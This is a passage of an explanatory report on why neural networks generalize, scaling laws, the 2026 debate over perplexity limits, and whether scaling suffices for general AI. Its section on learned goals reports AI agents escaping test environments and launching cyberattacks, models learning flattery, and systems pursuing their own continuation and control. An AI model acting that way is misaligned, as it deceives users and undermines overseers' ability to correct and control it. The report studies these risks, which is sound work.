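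Representation is the easiest of these questions to settle. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can fit any labels on n examples using only 2n + d weights, where d is the number of values in each example. The network first uses d weights to turn each example into a single number, different for every example. Each of its n ReLU units switches on just below one of those numbers. The first unit's output weight sets the answer for the lowest example, the second unit's corrects the answer for the next one without changing the first, and so on. For 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, this takes 103,072 weights, which is small by current standards. The result is little more than a lookup table, and there is no reason to expect it to do well on new images.

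Optimization is harder to explain. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a three-unit network can fit a set of examples is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Yet gradient training routinely fits large networks to their data and, as in the experiments of 1986, rarely gets stuck in a bad local minimum, for reasons that theory only partly explains.

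### Random labels

An experiment by Zhang's group provides the clearest evidence that the algorithm alone cannot explain generalization. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with one drawn at random, so one frog might be labeled a truck and the next a ship. They then trained the same networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The table gives the results for training without weight decay or other aids to generalization.

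| Network | Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | real | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception (small version) | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | real | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet (small version) | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | real | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

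Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The networks had memorized tens of thousands of meaningless labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than it did with the real labels. On ImageNet, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million images with labels assigned at random from 1,000 categories.

The architecture, the loss, the backward pass and the update rule were the same for both sets of labels, so the explanation for the 85.75% must involve the data, in particular some relation between the images and their real labels that the network could learn. The experiment also undercut the usual theory, which guarantees a small gap between training error and error on new cases if the set of functions available to the learner is limited enough. A network that can fit any labels is not limited in that sense, so the theory provides no useful guarantee for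 it.

Weight decay and similar techniques do not fully explain why the networks perform well on new images. Weight decay and random cropping together raised Inception's score on new images from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain that leaves most of the performance unexplained. The one exception to the general pattern was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit the random labels.

Gradient training evidently picks up the statistics of its inputs even when the labels carry no information. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that when networks train on randomly labeled images, the main directions of variation in the weights come to line up with those in the images. This can help when the network later trains on new images, though with some settings it hurts. The finding does not fully explain why networks generalize, and *On the Generalization Mystery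 in Deep Learning* (2022) concluded that no satisfactory explanation existed.

### Double descent

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed, in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, that as a model grows, its error on new cases falls, rises, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Statistics textbooks used to describe only the first fall and the rise, teaching that a model with too many adjustable numbers will fit the noise in its data and do badly on new cases. The error peaks at about the size where the model can just fit all of its training data, and larger models do better again.

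Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks that year, in *Deep Double Descent*. They trained residual networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 after randomizing 15% of the labels. The error on new images peaked near the width at which the networks could just fit the training set, then fell at larger widths. For some translation models near the peak, training on 4.5 times as much data made the results worse.

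A simple case shows why the peak occurs. Take a linear model with p weights and n noisy examples, where p is larger than n, so that many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. Suppose that training picks the one with the smallest weights. Trevor Hastie and colleagues worked out in 2019 that for large models with unrelated inputs, noise of variance σ² adds this much to the error:

extra error from noise = σ² / (p/n − 1)

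With 10% more weights than examples, the extra error is 10σ². With twice as many weights it is σ², and with eleven times as many it is 0.1σ². When the weights barely outnumber the examples, there is little freedom in choosing them, and they must take extreme values to fit every noisy point. A larger model can spread the noise over many weights, so the noise adds less error.

Extra weights are therefore not harmful in themselves. But the calculation assumes that training finds the smallest weights that fit the data, and double descent does not explain why it would.

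### A bias toward simple solutions

In linear models the reason is known. The gradient for one example is the error multiplied by that example's inputs, so if gradient descent starts from zero, the weights are always a sum of multiples of the training inputs. Suppose the only example has inputs (1, 2) and target 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it exactly, including (5, 0) and (0, 2.5). Gradient descent can only move along the direction (1, 2), so it ends at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. These weights have the smallest sum of squares of any solution (5, compared with 25 and 6.25 for the other two), even though the training objective includes no penalty for large weights.

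Zhang and colleagues gave this explanation but warned against relying on it too heavily, because smaller weights did not mean better generalization in their experiment. When they improved the preprocessing of images of handwritten digits, the overall size of the smallest solution's weights rose from about 220 to 390, while the error on new digits halved.

Deep networks also tend to learn simple solutions, although this tendency is harder to define. Harshay Shah and colleagues demonstrated it in 2020 in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They joined pairs of images so that every handwritten 0 came with a car and every handwritten 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, but the networks relied on the much simpler digit and did not use the vehicle. Accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters scrambled the digits, which shows that a network with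 this bias can fail when the simpler clue stops working.

It is not clear that gradient descent causes the preference for simple functions. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, by Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues in 2023, reports a test in which a program drew complete sets of weights at random until one classified every training example correctly. This is practical only with very few examples, but in those cases the networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent. The likely reason is that, for these architectures, simple functions take up much more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones do. If this holds at larger scale, much of the networks' ability to generalize comes from their architecture, and networks trained with another algorithm might generalize well too.

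### Grokking

In most networks, nobody can say exactly what solution training has found. Small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, provided an exception. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described one that learned division modulo 97 from half the possible problems. It fitted that half in under a thousand updates but did badly on the rest. Training continued with no apparent benefit until, after almost a million updates, the network also solved the problems it had never seen. Power's team called this delayed generalization "grokking".

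Neel Nanda and colleagues then read the learned method out of the weights of a similar network, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Its task was to add a and b modulo 113. The network worked as follows:

- It converted each number into an angle, 2πka/113 for a and 2πkb/113 for b, and represented the angle by its cosine and sine. It did this for five different values of k.
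- It combined them with the school identity cos(u + v) = cos u × cos v − sin u × sin v, and a similar one for the sine, which gave the angle for a + b.
- It scored each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), added up over the five values of k. Every one of these terms reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

For a wrong answer, some of the five terms are well below 1, so the right answer has the highest total. To check this account, Nanda's team removed the five frequencies from the network's computation, and the network gave wrong answers. Removing the other frequencies didn't make its answers worse.

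The measurements also partly explained the delay. The trigonometric method had been developing in the weights for a long time before accuracy on new problems jumped. Weight decay gradually favoured this method because it fits the data with smaller weights than a memorized table does. It then removed the memorized answers. This network did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure.

Backpropagation computed every one of these updates, but its two lines contain nothing about angles. The method came from the task, the architecture and the weight decay together. *The Clock and the Pizza*, by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues in 2023, showed that changes to the architecture led networks to a different method for the same addition task. Identifying an algorithm inside a large language model in this detail is much harder, and one clean arithmetic task is weak evidence about how such a model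 handles ordinary text.

### What theory added in 2025 and 2026

Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, that older theory already covers most of these findings. One of his tools is a bound that depends on how far a trained model can be compressed. Fix a code for describing models before looking at the data. If the trained model takes K bits in that code and had n training examples, then with 95% confidence:

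error on new cases ≤ training error + √((K × ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

If a network fits 50,000 images perfectly and can be compressed to 8,000 bits, the bound limits its error on new images to about 24%. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten classes has to store about 166,000 bits, so its bound is 107%, which guarantees nothing. The formula distinguishes the two cases even though the architecture and training are identical, which the classical theory could not do.

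Classical theorems connect generalization with the simplicity of the whole class of models a learner can choose from. Newer explanations use "simplicity" for a property of the single model that training produces, such as small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues think that using the same word hides an assumption that nobody has proved. The compression bound does not supply the missing proof, because it holds for any code fixed in advance, and a different code would make different models short. The bound can certify a good model once training has found one, but it is still an open question why gradient training should find models that are short in a code suited to photographs or language.

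Research on image generators has also made progress by asking when memorization happens. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), by Tony Bonnaire and colleagues, identified two separate times in training. Models begin to produce good new images at about the same point whatever the size of the training set. They begin to reproduce training images much later, and this second point comes later in proportion to the number of images. With enough data, there is a long period between the two when training can safely stop. Gradient descent has a role in this explanation, which depends on the course of training, but the amount of data determines how long the safe period lasts.

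### Scaling laws

For language models, practice is ahead of theory. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss on new text falls smoothly as models grow. With enough data, the loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so ten times as many parameters cut it by about 16%. They found similar curves for the amount of data and computation. They advised using most of any extra computation to train larger models. With ten times the computation, they recommended a model more than five times as large, trained on less than twice as much text.

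Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revised that advice in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. After training more than 400 models, they fitted this formula, where D is the number of training tokens:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a limited model and for limited data. Their estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The two exponents are close, so size and data should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with roughly the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher:

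| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Loss predicted by the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test, at a quarter of the size.

Both teams used backpropagation but reached different scaling laws. In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to details of the 2020 experiments, including how that team counted the computation in the output layer, how slowly it raised the learning rate at the start, and how it tuned the optimizer for each model size. The measured exponents depend on the whole training recipe and the kind of data. The chain rule does not imply a power law, and if the labels were random, no amount of extra data would improve performance on new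 cases.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and colleagues offer one explanation of the curves, based on the data. They assume that text requires a huge number of separate skills, and that the k-th most common is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α + 1). If a model learns the most common skills first and has room for n of them, the skills it still lacks add up to a loss proportional to n^−α, a power law whose exponent comes from the text. The theory fits artificial tasks built to match it, but it is hard to verify for real language because there is no agreed list of skills. If the theory is right, a smooth curve for the total loss can be made up of many abrupt gains, each too small to show.

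The scaling hypothesis holds that continuing to scale up models will be enough to reach general AI. This depends on loss continuing to fall with scale and on lower loss bringing the abilities that general AI requires, and backpropagation does not guarantee either.

### Why loss and ability differ

The link between loss and ability became a practical question in late 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies compare their models by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it contains the same information as the loss. The earlier guess about the cat's sofa had a loss of 1.41 and a perplexity of about 4.1, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words. Pachocki argued that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training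 a very good predictor. He wanted companies to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and to stay within them until they could understand and monitor their models better. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits eight days later.

The figures that OpenAI released support a broad link between lower perplexity and new abilities. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models, and that new abilities came with the drops: fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, then results on open problems in mathematics. These figures are logarithms of perplexity, since perplexity itself is never below 1. *Interpreting a recent acceleration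 in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the decline sped up about sevenfold in early 2026, from 0.022 to 0.156 a year.

The link does not show which abilities will appear. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the figure reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). When the chart appeared, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had forecast the earlier abilities from the loss.

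Jared Kaplan, by now chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But it takes no account of what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. Two reports on his argument, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give the figures for four OpenAI models:

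| Model | Pretraining loss | Score for overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and from models that reason before answering. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much models improve without a lower loss. Among models with equal perplexity, newer ones gained 6.9 points a year on an index of abilities. The best open models as a group gained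 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress came without any improvement in loss. The margin of error for that share runs from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov doubts whether the result applies to the leading companies' own models.

Perplexity also depends on things unrelated to ability. If a model gives a one-token word a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the same word is split into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, the perplexity per token is 4, even though the prediction is the same. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a direct comparison would be misleading. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without ever writing the letter Z. Such a model would give the first Z in the test text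 a probability of zero, which would make its perplexity infinite. They still support a limit on perplexity, because auditors would probably notice such tricks.

Both sides accept that a lower loss usually goes with greater ability, other things being equal. The imperfect match between loss and ability weakens forecasts that use pretraining loss curves to predict when general AI will arrive. It doesn't count against gradient training as a whole, because reinforcement learning also uses backpropagation.

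### In-context learning

In-context learning is perhaps the best example of an ability that nobody programmed into a model. Pretraining rewards only next-token prediction. But text is full of patterns that hold only within one document, such as a character's name or the layout of a table, and a model that picks these up while reading predicts better. The gradient therefore favours weights that carry out a kind of learning during the forward pass.

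Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic identified part of the mechanism behind in-context learning in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head is a part of the attention mechanism that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "Dursley" followed "Mr" earlier in the text, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mr". In the models they studied, these heads formed during a short period early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply at the same time. Removing the heads from small models showed that they contributed causally to in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

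A bolder theory holds that in-context learning is itself gradient descent, running inside the forward pass. Suppose a text gives two examples of an unknown rule, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and then asks about 4. A program that learns the rule y = w × x by gradient descent might start from w = 0:

- the gradient of half the squared error is −(3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = −15
- with a learning rate of 0.2, one step gives w = 3
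- the prediction for 4 is 3 × 4 = 12

The same prediction can be written without w, as 0.2 × (3 × (1 × 4) + 6 × (2 × 4)) = 12. A simplified attention layer does this calculation. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input and uses the results to weight the earlier outputs. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that one such layer can perform one step of gradient descent, and that small models trained on such problems learned almost the same solution.

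So a transformer can do this. Whether language models actually do is another matter, and several tests suggest that they mostly don't:

- Deqing Fu and colleagues found in 2023 that ordinary transformers trained on such problems homed in on the answer much faster than gradient descent would. They behaved more like Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss.
- Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi compared in-context learning with real gradient descent in the language model LLaMA-7B, also in 2023. The two responded differently to the order of the examples.
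- Sewon Min and colleagues gave 12 language models examples with random labels in 2022, and accuracy on many classification tasks hardly fell. Gradient descent on random labels would have taught the models nonsense. The examples seem to have served mainly to show which task was wanted. Jerry Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models do follow deliberately reversed labels, so this varies with size.

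A 2025 paper by Benoit Dherin and colleagues, *Learning without training*, takes a more general route. Suppose the earlier text changes the signal entering a layer from a to a + Δ. If W is the layer's weight matrix, the effect is the same as leaving the signal alone and changing the weights:

W(a + Δ) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (WΔ)aᵀ / |a|²

The identity is exact, and in a precise sense a prompt acts like a temporary change of weights. But the identity holds for any Δ, including one that makes the answer worse, so it cannot show alone that the implied weight change reduces any loss.

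The strong claim is therefore wrong, or at least unproven, for large language models. The weaker claim, that gradient training can produce a different and faster way of learning that works without any backward pass, is secure. The many small steps backpropagation takes during training therefore don't imply that the trained model must learn slowly when it is used.

### Low loss and learned goals

If training can produce a learning procedure nobody specified, it can also produce goals nobody specified. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this by training a network to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the network could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it often used those skills to run past the coin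 to the right-hand end.

Backpropagation had worked correctly. In every training level, "get the coin" and "run to the right" led to the same reward. Because the update depends only on the network's own probabilities and that reward, the training signal could not favour one over the other. Which one the network learned depended on whatever else shapes a solution, including the bias toward simple ones. More training on the same levels would have improved the score but still not favoured either one.

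In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, applies similar reasoning to current AI agents, some of which had escaped from test environments and launched cyberattacks in the months before he wrote. He uses words such as "seek" as shorthand for how a system behaves, without making any claim about consciousness. He identifies two sources of unintended goals. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text written by people who had goals, and it reproduces those goals along with the patterns in the text. Reinforcement learning then rewards what human raters approve of, which is not always what is true or safe. Flattery often scores better than an unwelcome fact, so models learn to flatter. Staying in operation and gaining control also help with almost any goal, so a system may come to pursue them without being rewarded for doing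 so.

Bengio offers these as hypotheses, and they are difficult to test on a large model because nobody can read its goals from its weights as Nanda's team read the method for addition. Some evidence comes from Anthropic, which has thousands of environments for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 reports that the company has found signs that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan gave this as a reason not to push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Greater ability does not correct the problem, because in Bengio's account a larger model that has trained for longer is better at finding actions that achieve its goals, whatever they are.

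## The view that scaling this method is enough for general AI

People who say "scaling is enough" may mean one of two things. The strong claim is that pretraining alone will produce general AI once companies train larger networks of the present kind with more text and computing power. The weak claim is that general AI will be a neural network trained by gradients, though perhaps with new objectives, kinds of data and surrounding software.

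Evidence against the strong claim is often compatible with the weak one. For instance, OpenAI made progress from 2023 to late 2025 with almost no fall in pretraining loss. This is evidence against the strong claim but fits the weak one, since reinforcement learning also uses gradients. Few prominent researchers now defend the strong claim in its pure form, though Pachocki's emphasis on prediction comes close.

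### How predicting text could lead to general ability

The best-known case for scaling dates from 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) argued that intelligence consists of simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a sufficient scale. On this view, nobody has to design a part for logic or planning, because a large enough network develops such abilities as the easiest way to do well on a wide enough range of problems.

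Gwern described what a model has to learn at each stage as its loss falls, to explain how a task that seems as simple as text prediction could lead to general AI. The loss figures are in bits per character, where one bit is the loss from guessing between two equally likely options.

| What the model has learned | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is, and where spaces go | 5 |
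| Which words exist, and how punctuation works | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | just under 3 |
| How to write sentences that begin to make sense | 2 |
| How to sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| Everything a human reader uses to predict text | 0.7 |

Gains in prediction become smaller and harder to achieve as a model improves. One of Gwern's examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that has not learned how names relate to pronouns has to guess between "she" and "he", which adds one bit to its loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so understanding the pronoun lowers the average loss by only 1/73, about 0.014 bits per character. Keeping track of who is alive in a story, or of what each character at a dinner is plotting, lowers the average by even less. Gwern concluded that a model could not predict text as well as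 people do without understanding what they understand.

The conclusion is plausible, but it concerns a model that has already reached a very low loss and doesn't establish that training will produce one. The arithmetic also gives a reason for doubt, because training only weakly favors an ability that barely lowers the loss. Gwern admitted that the argument had long seemed too much like a magic trick. Training might have needed more text than exists, or the model might have kept absorbing surface facts forever.

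GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind. Gwern had expected the gains from scaling to tail off at around 100 billion parameters, but they didn't, and GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2 at in-context learning. Gwern extended the loss curve and estimated that a thousand times more computation would lower the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, but knew of nobody who could say which abilities would follow.

Gwern compared GPT-2's loss of 3.3 with GPT-3's 1.73 and concluded that GPT-3 had halved the loss, but the first figure uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. If anything, this correction helps the argument, since a smaller fall in loss brought the same new abilities.

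Gwern used the labels "strong" and "weak" differently from this report. In the essay, the strong scaling hypothesis is that one scalable architecture is enough, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as it grows. The weak hypothesis, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, is that researchers must first invent the right algorithms piece by piece, roughly as if rebuilding a mammal's brain, and can then scale each piece. Gwern favoured the strong hypothesis, but called GPT "a big part" of general AI, not all of it. By this report's definitions, Gwern made the weak claim, imagining a much larger model, trained on video and robotics as well as text, at the core of an agent that plans and learns from rewards.

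### Computation against built-in knowledge

Gwern drew on an older argument about why simple methods win. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), who helped found reinforcement learning, described a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying. Then progress levels off, and a more general method that can use far more computation overtakes the program. Sutton attributed this to the exponentially falling price of computation, which gives methods that can use more of it a growing advantage over any period much longer than a research project.

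His examples come from four fields:

- In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened some 20 years later, with the help of learning from self-play.
- In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s. Deep learning later took the trend further.
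- In vision, researchers gave up hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes for networks that learn their own features.

Only part of this is evidence about gradient training. The 1997 chess program relied little on learning, and the speech systems of the 1970s were hidden Markov models, which are not neural networks. Sutton's lesson is that search and learning both keep improving with more computation, which would equally support a successor to backpropagation that used computation better. Even the vision networks had some knowledge built in. Convolution, for example, assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting elsewhere.

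So Sutton's essay does not commit him to either claim about scaling, and he is now a critic of large language models.

### Forecasts from computation

If ability depends mainly on computation, one can compare brains and machines by how much they have used. Jacob Cannell did this in 2022, proposing that the ability of any reasonably efficient learning system is proportional to its total training computation:

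P = C × T

C is the number of operations per step and T is the number of steps. For a brain, Cannell multiplied the number of synapses (connections between nerve cells) by about 100 operations per second and by the time the animal takes to mature. A honey bee has about 10⁹ synapses and matures in about 10⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁹ × 100 × 10⁶ = 10¹⁷ operations. For a human, Cannell used about 30 years as the time to mature.

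| System | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|
| Honey bee brain | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard brain | 10¹⁹ |
| AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go program) | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat brain | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven brain | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human brain | 10²⁵ |

The order looks roughly right within each group. Cannell expected from the trend that AI would become about as capable as a human between 2026 and 2032, and put the chance of general AI by 2032 at 75%. Cannell held only the weak claim, and thought some new algorithms might also be necessary.

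The estimate for humans is very uncertain. A synapse can pass about 100 signals a second but averages only about one. Counting the signals actually sent gives 10²³ operations, which GPT-3 exceeded in 2020, while counting the maximum gives 10²⁵, about what DeepSeek-V4-Pro took. The formula also treats operations in brains and computers as equally useful, although Hinton has suggested that backpropagation may be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. Computation also leads to learning only when an effective learner uses it. Cannell's table includes the computers that ran the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed about 5 × 10²⁸ operations without learning anything. The comparison therefore assumes that gradient training is efficient enough, which is a large part of what the debate is about.

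*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is an earlier forecast of this type and the most influential. It estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much computation such a system would need by comparison with several biological quantities. The largest was all the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations. She then projected how fast the available computation would grow, allowing for bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms. Her median date was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

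Cotra's forecast now looks too late, and the writer Scott Alexander examined why in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra came close on budgets and chip prices, but she expected better algorithms to make each unit of computation about 30% more useful every year, and the actual gain was about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, and had then lowered the rate. Progress was much faster on the harder problem of improving the best models. In total, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold or so she had expected.

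Small differences in the growth rate greatly change how long it takes to close such large gaps. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years to close at 3.6-fold growth a year, but about 12 years at 10.7-fold. The analyst John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model and got a date of 2030.

Alexander considers the premise of Cotra's forecast a success, though not its date, because progress has been smooth and driven by computation. The evidence gives less support to the stronger claim that scaling the method is enough. Of the 10.7-fold yearly growth, a factor of about 3.6 came from more computation and about 3 from better algorithms, so on a logarithmic scale nearly half came from improving the method. The forecast also cannot test its own premise, because Cotra's framework, as Epoch AI explains, already treats computation as a key bottleneck. She gave only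 a 10% probability to all her biological comparisons being too low. Yudkowsky objected at the time that an unforeseen new approach would probably make the whole calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks this has not happened so far, although he counts the arrival in 2024 of models that reason at length before answering as a change in the trend.

### The argument from past success

Much of the confidence in scaling rests on the record of one method in many fields. The inductive argument runs as follows:

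1. Since 2012, gradient training has beaten specialized methods at recognizing images, transcribing speech, playing Go and handling language, and by 2026 models trained this way were solving open problems in mathematics.
2. Many researchers had thought that these tasks needed quite different mechanisms. As computers mastered each one, the supposed core of human intelligence moved from planning in chess to vision, and then to language.
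3. Sceptics repeatedly predicted that progress was about to stall, and were wrong. People who extrapolated from computing power did better. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that affordable computers would rival the human brain in the 2020s.
4. Nobody has identified a clear boundary between the tasks that networks have mastered and the rest of human thought.
5. Gradient training will therefore probably master the rest.

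The record of recent forecasts supports the third step. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, though not by much, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Todd names four drivers of progress, all of which kept working, but the strong claim includes only pretraining and not reinforcement learning, extra computation at the time of use, or software that turns models into agents.

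### What laboratory leaders say

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the clearest case for scaling among the leaders of AI laboratories. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still held the view he had described in 2017 in "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argues that clever new techniques matter little compared with a few basics: the amount of computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and numerical stability. Next-token prediction and reward both count as scalable objectives. Amodei therefore rejects the strong claim as defined here, but holds a demanding version of the weak one, in which the main ingredients are already known.

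Amodei reported that reinforcement learning now scales the way pretraining did. On mathematics contests and many other tasks, scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the training time again. Patel objected that there was no public scaling law for reinforcement learning. He also asked why companies build practice environments for particular programs, such as spreadsheets, if their models will soon learn on the job as people do. Amodei answered that the purpose is to train models on a broad set of tasks. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalized poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the web and could roughly continue a list of house sizes and prices without being trained to. He expects a wide enough range of practice tasks to produce similar generalization.

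Amodei estimated a 90% chance that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The other half concerned tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

Leaders of Google DeepMind also expect general AI soon, but their short forecasts do not imply that scaling is enough. Hassabis expects it by 2028 or 2029, though 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) adds that his company still has several technical limits to overcome. The Decoder reported that Legg put the chance of his "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%. Yet Legg also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report on what might follow general AI. According to Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, the report says that enlarging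 the current recipe, which includes later training and extra computation at the time of use, would not be enough even for general AI. It mentions attempts to add almost unlimited context, continual learning and sounder decision-making. All of these could still use gradients, so Legg's position is compatible with the weak claim. The report also allows for a more radical change, such as networks of spiking artificial neurons on special chips, which might not be compatible with that claim.

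These statements need some discounting because the speakers run companies that raise money on the prospect of general AI and because, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the term has become looser. But Todd's comparison suggests that discounting such statements heavily would have been a mistake recently.

Most researchers were more doubtful when last asked. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). They were mainly judging something like the strong claim, and they answered before most of the progress that Todd found experts had underestimated.

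### How much the past successes prove

A simple calculation shows how far the inductive argument can reach. Suppose that fields of human ability were random draws from one pool, and that nobody knew in advance how often gradient training would succeed. After n successes in n attempts, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next m attempts all succeed:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

A record of successes can make the next one very likely and still leave complete success in doubt. After five successes, the chance of a sixth is 6/7, or 86%. But general AI needs the whole range of abilities, and the chance that the next 20 attempts all succeed is 6/26, or 23%. The exact numbers mean little, because one could count vision as a single success or as fifty.

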